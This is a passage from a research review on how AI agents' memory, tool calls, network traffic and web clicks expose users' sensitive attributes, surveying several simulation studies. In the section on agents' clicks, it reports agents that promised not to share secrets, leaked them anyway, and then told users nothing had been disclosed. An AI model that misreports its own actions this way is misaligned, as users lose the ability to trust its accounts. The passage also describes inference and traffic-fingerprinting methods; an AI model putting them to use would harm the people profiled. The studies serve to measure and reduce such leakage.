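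KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) focus on that later use in *Beyond Disclosure*. In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about a past diagnosis. The survivor talks to a chatbot about fear of the cancer returning, and later asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance form. The chatbot draws on its memory to draft answers that mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, but not cancer. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues call this a compositional privacy harm, which has three conditions: each step is lawful by itself, the harm requires every step, and the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information.

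This is consistent with Bun and colleagues, since a general link between hospital visits and illness can be harmless to publish and still hurt someone when an insurer applies it to them. The disagreement is over inferences that nobody shares. Suppose an agent's memory contains "user is Muslim" when "eats halal" would have been enough for every booking. For Salha-Galvan and Xu, this can already be a privacy problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) adds that users may regard even accurate inferences about their sexual orientation or finances, for example, as violations. Surveys would have to establish how people actually react, but the entry also creates a practical risk, because the agent can consult it in a later task where using it is inappropriate.

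### Contextual integrity as an alternative

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people share the information, and violates privacy otherwise. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) explain in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that a full description of a flow has five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "with consent" or "in confidence".

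For a restaurant booking, Dana is the subject, her agent is the sender and the restaurant is the recipient. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) treats a name, phone number, dietary restrictions and allergies as appropriate to share for such a booking, but not other health conditions. In an example of oversharing from Gabriel and colleagues, an assistant explains that the restaurant must be within walking distance of a sexual health clinic because the user's partner has an appointment there.

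Sharing a fact can be appropriate in one exchange and not in another. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a shopper's home address. The delivery team may have it after checkout, but another customer who is chatting about laptops may not. A courier who joins the laptop discussion may not have it either, because the courier isn't arranging a delivery at the time. An agent that always withholds the address also fails, because the parcel can't be delivered without it.

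*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that the theory covers only meaningful items of data, such as a person's age, and leaves out browsing behaviour and anything an observer infers. It also objects that a theory built on norms can't be used to condemn a practice that has become normal. For example, if every booking service profiled its diners, diners would expect to be profiled.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum partly concede the first objection, because appropriate flows can still lead to inappropriate inferences. They propose regulating more than the type of data. US health privacy rules, for example, specify who may receive medical information and what each recipient may do with it. Similar rules could let a restaurant read a dietary note but not build a religious profile from it. As for the second objection, an established norm is legitimate under the theory only if it serves the purposes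 of its setting, and religious profiling doesn't help people eat out.

They also warn against overestimating what AI can infer. When a model reaches a conclusion through a chain of proxies, which they call "proxy hopping", the errors can compound. For example, an observer who infers a halal diet from a halal note, and then a religion from the diet, can be wrong at either step.

The two approaches can give different verdicts on the same booking:

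| What happens | As a side channel | Under contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen reads "halal" in Dana's note | A leak in the broad sense, since the note is evidence of religion | Appropriate, since the kitchen needs the dietary rule |
| The agent adds "the guest is Muslim" | Not a side channel, since this is direct disclosure | Inappropriate, since the kitchen doesn't need her religion |
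| The restaurant's marketing tool uses the note to list likely Muslim customers | The same evidence with a new observer | Inappropriate, since the recipient and the purpose have changed |
| Dana's internet provider records her visit to a halal restaurant's website | A side channel in the narrow sense | Carrying the traffic is appropriate, but profiling her from it probably isn't |

The kitchen's case matters most for the design of an agent, because an agent designed only to reduce leakage would drop the word "halal", and Dana would get a meal she can't eat. A test that measures how well an observer can guess her religion from the note would give the same score for the kitchen and the marketing tool's mailing list, although only the mailing list breaks the terms on which she wrote the note.

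The side-channel approach is easier to test than contextual integrity, because a researcher can compare an agent's choices with and without a secret and needn't ask anyone what is proper. Contextual integrity depends on norms that people may not share. Gabriel and colleagues note that giving someone's contact details to the emergency services may seem harmless to one person and threatening to another whose community has had bad experiences with the state. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also accept that some information flows have no norm at all, so the theory may not determine whether they are appropriate. For example, diners probably have few expectations about what a booking service may infer from ten dinners, although they have long had expectations about what a waiter may repeat.

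## Simulated users: what memory, tool calls and network traffic reveal

Researchers can check whether an observer has guessed someone's religion correctly only if they have both the person's task history and the true answer, and few people want to share either. Many researchers therefore use simulated users. They give a language model a profile, have it ask an agent for help as that person might, and record the interaction. A second model plays the observer and tries to recover the profile from part of the record.

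The observers in the four studies below only read. They differ mainly in how much they can see:

| What the observer reads | Study | Simulated users | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of every conversation | Kaneko and colleagues | 300, with 80 conversations each | 24 attributes |
| Tool calls | Duan and colleagues | 1,000, with four tasks each | 17 attributes |
| Domain names, times and data volumes | Jeong and colleagues | 35, with seven sessions each | 32 traits |
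| Size and timing of encrypted packets | *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* | 5,538, plus 49 real people | Occupational group |

### How an agent's guess enters its memory

Kaneko and colleagues took their 300 profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Each profile has one respondent's real combination of attributes, including age, race, Hispanic origin, disability, income and citizenship. The researchers picked respondents so that rare values would appear, which makes the group more varied than the US population. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and wrote 80 requests for each profile. Four other models served as the assistant in separate runs. The assistant had no tools, so it could suggest a restaurant but not book one.

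Each user brought the same 80 requests to two versions of the assistant. One read its summaries of all earlier sessions before replying, and the other started each session without them. Both versions wrote a summary after every session, so any difference between the two sets of summaries could come only from the conversations. Other benchmarks, such as StreamProfileBench (2026), measure what an existing history or stream of activity reveals. This design tests how the assistant's use of the history changes what users add to it.

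After every fifth session, the assistant's model read the whole record and chose a value for each attribute, or "undetermined", which counted as wrong. The study calls the result leakage:

leakage = average over users of Σ wₐ × (1 if the guess for attribute a is correct, otherwise 0)

The weights wₐ add up to 1. Each is proportional to 1/(1 + the attribute's total overlap with the others), where the overlap between two attributes runs from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each determines the other. Two attributes that determine each other and are unrelated to the rest therefore count as one. This keeps income, for example, from counting almost twice because it appears as both personal income and household income.

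After 80 sessions, average leakage was 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, got 66.3% and 58.5% from the same records. Early on, memory sometimes reduced leakage because users had less to explain and so wrote less. Later, memory increased leakage, and the gap generally grew. Memory also raised the average helpfulness rating from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5 for two of the assistants, which gives users a reason to leave it on.

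The 59.3% is harder to interpret than the six-point gap because Kaneko and colleagues show the guessing baseline only as a line on a chart, without a number, and because the score mixes yes-or-no attributes with one that has 234 possible values. They also report no separate accuracy for race, Hispanic origin or location. Location here means a census area with at least 100,000 residents, so even a correct guess would not reveal a home address.

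The gap comes from a loop, which is easiest to see with an invented example. Suppose Dana asks for dinner ideas for after sunset during Ramadan, and the assistant's summary mentions this. Later that month she wants help planning a work event, and the assistant suggests a date "once your fast is over". Dana only cares about the venue, so she lets the remark pass. The next summary says that she is fasting for Ramadan, which she never said. (Religion was not one of the 24 attributes, but the steps are the same.)

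Kaneko and colleagues call the assistant's remark a presupposition because it makes sense only if the attribute has a certain value, though it doesn't state that value. The assistant can also state a value outright or ask the user to confirm it. The study calls all three kinds of remark "mentions". In the loop, the assistant draws on memory to make a mention, the user reacts, and the reaction goes back into memory.

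Several comparisons support this explanation. In the first session, when memory was still empty, users stated an attribute's value in about 14% of their messages with either assistant. In later sessions, the rates for their opening messages were also similar, at 21.2% with memory and 20.5% without. The rates differed only after the assistant had replied, at 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. With memory, 38.1% of replies mentioned a value that came only from an earlier session. Users confirmed 28% of the mentions they saw, corrected 5%, and did neither for 66%.

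If a user doesn't correct something the assistant says about them, it can end up in the summary. The model that wrote the summaries had instructions to record only what the user said and leave out the assistant's assumptions. It still recorded values that came only from the assistant in 2% of cases, counting each attribute in each summary as one case. With 24 attributes, that is about one such entry every two sessions.

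To test whether the loop reinforces itself, the researchers continued the runs from session 41 to 50 while another model edited the assistant's replies. It removed every mention of about a third of the attributes, chosen at random, and left another third alone. Users later stated the value for the first time for 58 of every 1,000 untouched attributes and 37 of every 1,000 edited ones. If a mention affected only the user's next message, the edits should have prevented about 9 disclosures per 1,000, but they prevented 21. The other 12 or so are consistent with the loop, because a remark the assistant never makes can't be confirmed, recorded and repeated later.

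### Why correcting or refusing doesn't help much

About 3% of replies carried forward a wrong value remembered from an earlier session. Users corrected 31% of these, and the model predicted 33% of them again at the next check. A correction fixes the record but can also reveal the true value. For example, someone who replies "No, I'm divorced" has disclosed their marital status.

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a version in which they told users not to state or confirm any attribute, and a filter rejected messages that did. These users corrected only 3% of the wrong values, and the model predicted 52% of them again. Withholding this information may have hidden the users' true attributes, but it left false ones in the record that a later reader could act on.

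Users in this version could also decline to discuss an attribute, and they did so more often when the true answer was sensitive:

| Attribute | How often users declined | Correct guesses for people with the sensitive value | Correct guesses for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | Uninsured 21%, insured 7% | 27%, or 41% after a refusal | 90%, or 71% after a refusal |
| Citizenship | Non-citizens 24%, citizens 5% | 23%, or 39% after a refusal | 94%, or 80% after a refusal |
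| Disability | Disabled 18%, others 6% | 29%, or 38% after a refusal | 86%, or 74% after a refusal |

Uninsured users declined three times as often as insured users, so a refusal triples the odds that someone is uninsured. The model's guesses shifted toward "uninsured", becoming more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. Insured users therefore risked being wrongly labelled uninsured, although some of the wrong answers may have been "undetermined".

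In the same figures, when the model did not refuse to answer, it was right about 94% of citizens but only 23% of non-citizens, so the overall score is a poor guide to its accuracy on the people with the most to lose. Much of its success therefore probably came from giving the common answer, as with the observer in the first section who labelled everyone Christian.

The refusals are weaker evidence. Claude chose when to decline, so the 21% and 7% reflect its assumptions about what people find sensitive. If real people with insurance are as reluctant to discuss it as people without, a refusal doesn't indicate whether someone is insured.

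### A pilot with eight people

Kaneko and colleagues also recruited eight people, who each had 30 conversations with the assistant about their own lives. The researchers asked them not to state their age, sex, location, place of birth, income, education, occupation or marital status. The assistant's access to memory switched on or off every five sessions.

By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each participant. It inferred 31 attributes correctly for the first time in sessions with memory and 7 in sessions without. All eight participants had more of these first correct inferences in sessions with memory. If memory made no difference and each participant were equally likely to have more in either kind of session, the chance of all eight having more with memory would be 1 in 256.

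The pilot is less informative about inference from indirect cues. Of the 34 attributes that the model had right at the end, participants remembered stating 25, despite the instruction, and couldn't recall stating the other 9. Most of these successes therefore involved direct disclosure. The list of attributes included location only at the state level and left out ethnicity, religion and health. The pilot also has no guessing baseline, which matters for attributes that are easy to guess, such as sex.

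The participants' responses support one part of the simulation. They let 80% of the assistant's mentions stand and confirmed 11%, while simulated users on the same schedule let 89% stand and confirmed 2%. Real people may therefore reinforce the loop more than these simulated users did.

### What tool calls reveal

PrivacyTrace, the benchmark by Duan and colleagues, uses 1,000 invented adults from 26 countries. Their mix of ages, religions, education levels and other characteristics roughly matches published statistics. For each person, a model that could see the whole profile wrote one task each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. A simulated user then talked to an agent, which used real tools from 25 MCP servers. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 per task.

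The observer had to guess all 17 attributes and got 26.25% right. The same model got 17.97% right when it saw only the list of attributes. Both figures include name, email address, phone number and government ID, which observers almost never got right. Without these four, accuracy was about 34%, compared with at most 24% from the list alone.

Of the 16,000 guesses at identifiers, 35 were correct: 34 names and one phone number. This is very weak evidence about real bookings, because the model that planned the tasks had instructions to leave out names, phone numbers, email addresses and government IDs. Most traces therefore probably contained no identifiers to find, whereas real restaurant bookings usually include the guest's name and phone number.

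The researchers also hid parts of the trace to see which ones mattered:

| What the observer sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Tool descriptions and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus arguments | 27.71% |
| The same, plus results but no arguments | 24.54% |
| The complete trace | 26.25% |

If an agent calls a restaurant search and then a booking tool, the observer learns only that someone is going out to eat, which people of every religion and income do. The arguments to those calls record what this user wants, such as Persian food, halal meat and a table near certain coordinates. Predictions from the order of calls scored even lower than guessing, perhaps because the model inferred too much from the choice of tools.

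Results are less useful because they also describe things the user never chose. A search for Dana's dinner might return thirty restaurants, of which she will visit one. This may be why the complete trace scored slightly lower than the version without results. Duan and colleagues point out that the overall score can't distinguish results that distract from results that merely repeat the arguments.

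A service can learn a good deal about a user from its own calls. The researchers compared what one server could infer with what an observer who saw every call in the task could infer, using the same cases. The baseline was 17.95%, one server reached 24.24%, and the observer reached 27.33%, so the single server got about two thirds of the improvement available from the whole task. The most revealing servers included those for map coordinates, flight searches, web searches, weather and time.

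A gateway that linked all four of a person's tasks reached 32.77%, nearly 15 points above guessing, compared with about 8 points above for one task. The gain less than doubled with four times as many tasks, as one would expect if many of the clues overlap. Shopping was the most revealing area, at 31.86%, followed by travel at 28.33%. Health tasks reached only 23.25%, so a person who worried only about their medical requests would overlook much of what their other tasks reveal.

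The choice of observer model made little difference. Four models scored between 25.29% and 28.32%. Running the default model on all 4,000 traces cost $46.49, or just over one cent per trace.

### Ethnicity, religion and location in PrivacyTrace

Observers who saw a single task correctly guessed citizenship 57.73% of the time, religion 50.03%, ethnicity 49.85% and current location 38.40%. For ethnicity, they had to name one of ten broad groups, such as East Asian, Black or Latino. A guess of "Middle Eastern or North African" would count as correct for Dana, although it wouldn't reveal that her family is Iranian. For location, they had to name the city and country, but not the street or neighbourhood.

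Duan and colleagues plot a baseline for each attribute but don't give the numbers, though some can be roughly estimated from their target population. About 27% of that population lives in China, so always guessing "China" would be right about citizenship roughly 27% of the time. China, Japan and South Korea make up 30% of the population, and India, Pakistan and Bangladesh make up 31%, so always guessing either "East Asian" or "South Asian" would be right about ethnicity roughly 30% of the time. The country figures alone don't give a baseline for religion.

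Accuracy of 50% or 58% is well above these figures, but geography may explain much of the difference. If an agent looks up the weather in Jakarta, the user probably lives in Indonesia. An observer can then guess Indonesian citizenship, Southeast Asian ethnicity and Islam from the city name alone, but would guess the same for the user's neighbours.

This matters for restaurant bookings because a company that takes bookings in one city already knows where its customers eat and wants to know how they differ. Testing whether it could pick out Dana would require comparing her with other people in her city, and PrivacyTrace doesn't report that comparison.

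In another of the study's experiments, a model's earlier guesses slightly improved its later ones, even though more than half of the earlier guesses were wrong. The model first guessed only the attributes that it thought the trace supported. It chose 17% of the attributes and got 46% of those right. It then had to guess the rest from these answers alone, and was right 21.78% of the time, compared with 18.48% for the same attributes with no earlier answers to build on.

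### What domain names reveal

A network operator can't read tool arguments, but it may see which domains an agent contacts. Jeong and colleagues tested this with agents that research a question by reading many websites. They took 50 invented people, each with 32 traits, from an existing dataset and chose five of each person's traits at random. GPT-4o then wrote 21 to 35 research questions per person that included these traits explicitly or implicitly, spread over seven sessions to imitate a week of use.

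An agent researched the questions, with instructions to visit at least five pages for each. The researchers removed well-known advertising and analytics domains and very small packets from the agent's traffic, since these reveal little about what the user wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the observer and tried to list each person's traits, given three solved examples and the traffic from all of that person's sessions. The test covered 35 of the 50 people.

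The average score was 0.98 for health insurance, 0.90 for veteran status and 0.88 for employment status. Race, religion, sex and marital status scored between 0.73 and 0.77. Political views, citizenship, place of birth and income scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct guesses. For age, the score falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the error grows to 30 years, so a guess six years off scores 0.8. For income, an error of $40,000 also scores 0.8. Only one-word answers need an exact match. For answers of several words, a language model measures how similar the guess is to the truth, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit.

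Jeong and colleagues describe the scores as well above random but report no guessing baseline. That baseline could be very high for the highest scores. About nine in ten Americans have health insurance, and more than nine in ten adults have never served in the military. If the invented people resemble the US population, an observer who ignored the traffic and always gave the most common answer would score about 0.9 on both.

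The researchers also deliberately wrote the five chosen traits into the questions, so the questions contained some of the answers. Those traits usually scored above 0.7. Other traits generally scored lower, though often above 0.5. This second group is closer to Dana's situation, but without a baseline it is hard to say how much the observer learned about these traits.

The effect of watching for longer is clearer, because both results use the same scoring. With three sessions, the observer scored above 0.7 on 6 to 10 traits for most people. With seven sessions, the number of traits rose to 12 to 14, and to 19 for some people.

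The researchers also had a model reconstruct the user's question from the domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reconstructions scored 0.77 for having the same goal as the original and 0.52 for having the same meaning. Adding the timing of each visit did not consistently improve the scores, so most of the useful information was in the domain names. When only a tenth of the domains were visible, the same-goal score was still 0.61.

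A research agent gives an observer much more evidence than a booking does. It visits about 70 domains or more for one question, and the mix of clinics, forums and government sites can be distinctive. Dana's agent may contact only a booking site and a restaurant. Most of the evidence would then be the restaurant's domain name, and how much it reveals would depend on how well it indicates the cuisine.

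### What encrypted packets reveal

When the agent runs on its provider's servers, someone watching the user's connection can still see how much data passes between the user and the provider, and when, but not those domains. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, a system that uses these patterns to work out which specialised agent someone is using, and then what they do for a living.

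Agents produce different traffic patterns because they work differently. An agent that makes a picture sends some text, pauses, then sends a large burst of data, while a plain conversation produces a steadier flow. AgentPrint divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and the volume of data in each, and feeds the counts to a neural network. In tests where the user was always using one of 50 known agents, the network identified the right one 86.7% of the time.

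AgentPrint then infers a person's occupation from the agents they use. A person who often uses a coding agent is more likely to be a software engineer than a nurse, and each additional agent narrows the possible occupations. To test this, the researchers simulated workers from O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks of 923 occupations, and sorted the occupations into 12 groups. The system could name three groups for each person, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

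It succeeded for 58.9% of the 5,538 simulated workers, and for 73.9% of those in occupations where language models can help with more of the tasks. If the groups were equally common, three random guesses among the 12 would succeed 25% of the time. The baseline is higher if some groups are much larger, because an observer could always guess the three largest.

The simulation may also make occupations too easy to infer, because the simulated workers' tasks come from descriptions of each occupation, and AgentPrint uses descriptions of work activities to decide which agents suit which occupations. Real people also use agents for hobbies, homework and their families. The researchers tested the method on 49 people who had used agents before, and reached 69.1% from their usage preferences. This is encouraging, but the group is small and the test covers occupation, not ethnicity, religion or health.

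AgentPrint depends on people using different agents for different purposes. If Dana books every restaurant through the same general assistant as millions of other people, an observer who identifies the assistant learns almost nothing about her. The experiments also assume that each user talks to one agent at a time and that an observer can separate this traffic from the user's other browsing.

### What simulated users leave out

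In all four studies, the researchers or their models decided how each simulated user's traits would affect the user's behaviour. Claude received all 24 attributes before writing each request and was instructed to make the request plausible for that person. The planner in PrivacyTrace received the full profile, and GPT-4o was instructed to work certain traits into its questions. An observer's success therefore partly measures whether one model can recognise the associations between traits and behaviour that another model wrote in.

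In the earlier restaurant example, the probability that a user belonged to a group fell from 98% to about 55% when members made 18% of their bookings at restaurants serving the group's cuisine, rather than 40%. An observer that learned the 40% figure from a simulation would do well on simulated users but be far too confident about real people if their share were closer to 18%.

In PrivacyTrace, the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, planned the tasks, simulated the user, ran the agent and served as the default observer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher as observers, so the observer's success doesn't depend on using the same model for both simulation and inference. But different models are trained on much of the same text and may share the same stereotypes, so a different observer may still guess correctly by relying on the stereotypes that shaped the simulated user's behaviour.

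Matching the population's demographics doesn't ensure that simulated users behave like real ones. For example, PrivacyTrace can contain the right share of Muslims in each country and still have them shop and travel in ways that real Muslims don't. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests on real users who consent.

Changing the model that plays the user can change the size of a result. When Kaneko and colleagues replaced Claude with Mistral Small 4 and had it write new requests, the effect of memory grew from 6 points to 11 for one assistant and from 5 to 8 for another. Memory increased leakage in both versions, so the direction of the effect is more believable than any particular number. Memory also increased leakage when it was stored in two other ways, and the effect was smallest when the assistant retrieved only the five summaries most relevant to the current message.

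Such comparisons are the most useful part of the simulations. The users with and without memory had the same profiles and requests, and the observers who saw arguments or results were reading the same tasks. An unrealistic link between traits and behaviour could change the size of these differences but is less likely to create them. It would affect the accuracy for a particular trait much more directly.

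Simulations can also miss clues that real people leave. Claude had to make each request differ in topic from all earlier ones, which rules out a habit such as Dana's six Persian dinners. PrivacyTrace has only one travel task per person. Real histories repeat the same restaurant, friends and journey home. These repetitions may reveal more about a person than varied requests do, or they may only repeat one clue.

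None of the four studies limits the observer to restaurant bookings. A simulation could do this by generating a series of bookings, including repeat visits, for people in one city and hiding their other tasks from the observer. But it would still need data from real diners on how often members of each group, and everyone else, choose each cuisine.

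## Simulated tasks: what an agent's messages and choices reveal to outsiders

The observers in the previous section read records of users' requests, but an agent can also reveal things the user never asked it to mention. Suppose a colleague invites Dana to a team dinner. Her agent, which remembers her earlier bookings, accepts for her and asks for shared dishes without pork. Dana only wanted to accept, but her colleague now has a clue to her religion.

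Several research teams have used invented users to test how often agents reveal sensitive personal attributes. An outsider could learn these attributes from what the agent writes, which options it clicks, or how its memory shapes its answers to a series of requests.

### What agents write to other people

Huang and colleagues tested replies like the one to Dana's colleague. They gave each of 10 invented people a memory with 27 ordinary entries about their background, plans and habits. They added three records that pointed to one of 10 sensitive attributes: type 1 diabetes, hypertension, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress or low income. An agent with this memory then answered one of 10 routine messages about hotels, travel, meals or meetings. They excluded implausible pairings, such as pregnancy for a male persona, which left 950 cases.

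A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, played the recipient. It saw only the agent's reply and was allowed up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Each guess had to name the attribute itself, so "wants a low-sodium meal" was not valid. The researchers measured a guessing baseline without the three sensitive records and subtracted it from the results.

In a case similar to the earlier hotel example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol replied to a conference coordinator on behalf of Paula Phillips, whose memory includes records of type 1 diabetes. It asked for a refrigerator "suitable for storing insulin", and the guesser's first guess was diabetes. When the memory lacked the diabetes records, the guesser guessed only that Paula was vegetarian.

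Some tasks require an agent to share private information, so the researchers needed a rule for what each task requires. Three models read every memory entry and listed any restriction it stated outright, such as a meeting that makes the user unavailable on Friday at 11:30. They then judged whether a reply to each message had to address that restriction. The models disagreed on 36 of 660 judgments, and the researchers settled those by hand. In 98 of the 100 combinations of attribute and message, the reply didn't have to address anything in the three sensitive records, so a correct guess counted as a leak.

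The rule is strict because it ignores needs that a memory implies but doesn't state. Paula might want a refrigerator for her insulin, for example. A request for a kosher meal also counts as a leak if the memory shows that the user is Jewish but never says that they keep kosher. Huang and colleagues answer that an agent can often meet such needs discreetly, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. This works less well for a kosher meal, because the agent has to name it to order it.

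The table shows the results when the agent's instructions asked for a personalised reply and said nothing about privacy:

| Model | A reply names the attribute | First guess is correct | One of three guesses is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
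| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 61.3% |

The guesser can also read attributes that the agent states outright, so the last two columns probably include most of the direct disclosures. Cues alone therefore add only about 6 percentage points for Muse-Spark-1.3, but about 30 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Telling the agents not to overshare lowered the rates for every model, but the guesser could still infer many attributes.

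These figures overstate the risk from a single message. The agent wrote five replies in each case, and a case counted as a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. A single GPT-6.1-Sol reply would leak between about 8% of the time, if only one of the five replies was revealing in each leaking case, and about 41% of the time, if all five were.

Many of the cues were small requests that the agent had added to be helpful:

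| Attribute | Examples of cues in the replies |
|---|---|
| Judaism | A certified kosher meal; being back before sundown on Friday |
| Islam | No pork in shared dishes; a quiet space for prayer |
| Hypertension | A lower-sodium dish; no added salt |
| Pregnancy | Fully cooked food; non-alcoholic drinks; an aisle seat |
| Low income | A longer ride to save money |

Some of these requests are weak evidence on their own, since many people avoid alcohol or prefer an aisle seat. But an agent with information about a pregnancy may make several of them in one message, and the combination is much stronger evidence.

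An agent can reveal an attribute even when its memory doesn't name it. In the main test, 24 of the 30 sensitive records named the attribute. When the researchers removed those mentions and kept the other facts, GPT-6.1-Sol stated the attribute in only 2.2% of cases, but the guesser's first guess was still correct in 30.3%. Dana's history likewise contains plenty of evidence about her religion but no entry that states it.

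More reasoning mainly helped GPT-6.1-Sol avoid the obvious mistake of direct disclosure, which fell from 18.1% to 4.9% as reasoning effort went from low to high. The rate of correct first guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

An agent can also reach a sensitive conclusion by combining records that reveal little separately. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that prepares an employee's weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch with Jason M. The contacts list identifies Jason as a recruiter at a competitor, and the employee's search history includes "non-compete validity". The agent concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and puts this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, who needed to know only about the lunch expense.

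Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases in which two or more tool results together are enough to support a sensitive conclusion, but no single result is. They started each case with the conclusion and split the evidence for it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment in a tool result that also contained something the task needed, then wrote a harmless request that required all of those results. The agent chose from six tools, some of them irrelevant, and received results that the researchers had prepared.

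On average, six models completed the task in 98.0% of cases and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Every model revealed it in at least 86.4% of cases. The leakage rate was 78.7% when the task needed two tools and 93.4% when it needed five, but these were different tasks, so the number of tools may not explain the whole increase.

Qiao and colleagues point out that the 88.6% does not estimate how often this happens in real use. They designed every case so that an agent doing its job would see all the evidence. They also counted any final answer that stated or clearly implied the conclusion, regardless of who would read it. The harm is much smaller if an agent tells Dana something she already knows about herself than if it tells her employer.

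But the agents didn't have to reveal the conclusion to finish the task. In one case, two models had to check whether an anonymised record matched an identity-verification file. Both chose the same tools and received the same results. GPT-5.4 only confirmed the match, while Qwen3-32B also explained that a code in the record concerned custody and a court outcome.

### What agents click

Agents that browse websites can reveal information about a user through their choices, even if they write nothing. Shahriar and colleagues tested the two-website set-up described earlier with 20 kinds of secret, 100 tasks and six models. In one example, the agent learns the user's subscription tier on the first website. The second website is a help centre with separate guides for Free, Plus and Premium subscribers, any of which could reveal the user's tier if the agent opened it, and a general guide that reveals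 nothing.

Every session began with the same instruction from the user: "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

The researchers use "cold" for sessions in which the agent skipped the first website. As further checks, they gave agents each possible secret in turn, shuffled the order of the options, and kept the secret out of the web addresses.

The test had 9,760 sessions, and agents held a secret in 7,630 of them. In those sessions, they chose the option matching their secret 61.1% of the time. Agents with a different secret chose that option only 1.2% of the time. Agents chose the general option in 87.2% of cold sessions, which had no secret, but in 31.2% of sessions with one. This is strong evidence that what the agents read on the first website changed what they clicked on the second.

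In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote in its notes, before reaching the second website, that it would not share the private information it had learned. It still revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. One likely reason is that the agents thought of disclosure as typing something into a form and didn't consider what their clicks would reveal to the website.

The agents also missed leaks when reporting to users. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. In one session, Claude opened the Premium guide and told the user that it had used the plan's name only internally, to choose the right guide, but the website's access log recorded which guide it had opened.

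Some secrets leaked far more than others. For each one, the researchers took the percentage of sessions in which agents chose the matching option and subtracted the percentage in which cold agents chose it:

| Type of secret | Increase over cold sessions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items, such as occupation, subscription tier or ownership of a document | 72.8 to 95.6 |
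| Sensitive affiliations, reading interests and credit relationships | 53.6 to 57.5 |
| Services where the user has an account, such as a bank or health provider | 2.6 to 13.9 |

The figure was 2.6 points for the user's bank and 2.8 for their health provider. In 88.1% of the health-provider sessions, agents entered the user's details by hand instead of importing them from the provider. The instruction mentions "my other accounts", so agents may have recognised these choices as disclosures more easily.

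The wording of the tasks may also explain part of the difference. Some instructions were to use the route or guide that "applies" to the user, which an agent could reasonably read as permission to use what it knew. The instruction for the bank task was only to choose a payment method. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because agents also had a high rate of leaking how users sign in to their accounts, and the instruction for that task was only to get the user through a verification step.

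Agents were also more likely to reveal a secret that they had already used. Leaks rose by an average of 70.7 points over cold sessions when the first task required the secret, compared with 32.0 points when the secret merely appeared on the page. Agents had written the secret in their notes in 93.3% of sessions where the task required it and 25.5% of those where it only appeared. Once it was in the notes, they leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases. If these results carry over to the earlier example, Dana's agent would be more likely to choose the Persian restaurant after she had asked it where her parents were born than after it had only skimmed the family email that mentions Iran.

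Shahriar and colleagues used simple websites they had built. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, instead sent agents to the live Amazon and eBay sites. The researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks, each with a message, email or chat that mixed useful details with irrelevant ones. For example, a shopper who needs affordable glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. They ran the tasks with three OpenAI models and two agent programs, Browser-Use and AutoGen, for 1,080 runs in total. A language model then checked each step for irrelevant details the agent had revealed.

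An agent can reveal the divorce by typing "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search box. It can also type only "glucose test strips" and then click on a filter for divorce-party supplies. The table shows how often agents running GPT-4o directly revealed an irrelevant detail in each way:

| Site and agent program | Typed text | Clicks and navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Browser-Use | 182 | 905 |
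| Amazon, AutoGen | 4 | 223 |
| eBay, AutoGen | 46 | 342 |
| eBay, Browser-Use | 58 | 28 |

Clicks and navigation revealed more than typed text in three of the four combinations. Roh and colleagues summarise the difference as a factor of five, which comes from Browser-Use with GPT-4o on Amazon. With the other two models, the factor for the same program and site is less than two. The difference also shrinks when we include details that the agent only hinted at. In those GPT-4o runs, the agent produced 325 such hints in typed text and 45 through clicks, which brings the totals to 507 and 950.

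It is less clear how many of these events matter for privacy, because many of the details that the researchers labelled irrelevant are ordinary shopping preferences. In one task, the shopper says that they really want test strips with Bluetooth, but the researchers count a click on a Bluetooth product as oversharing. That click reveals much less to a website than information about a divorce would. When the researchers compared search queries, they found that the models filtered out health information effectively but included lifestyle preferences.

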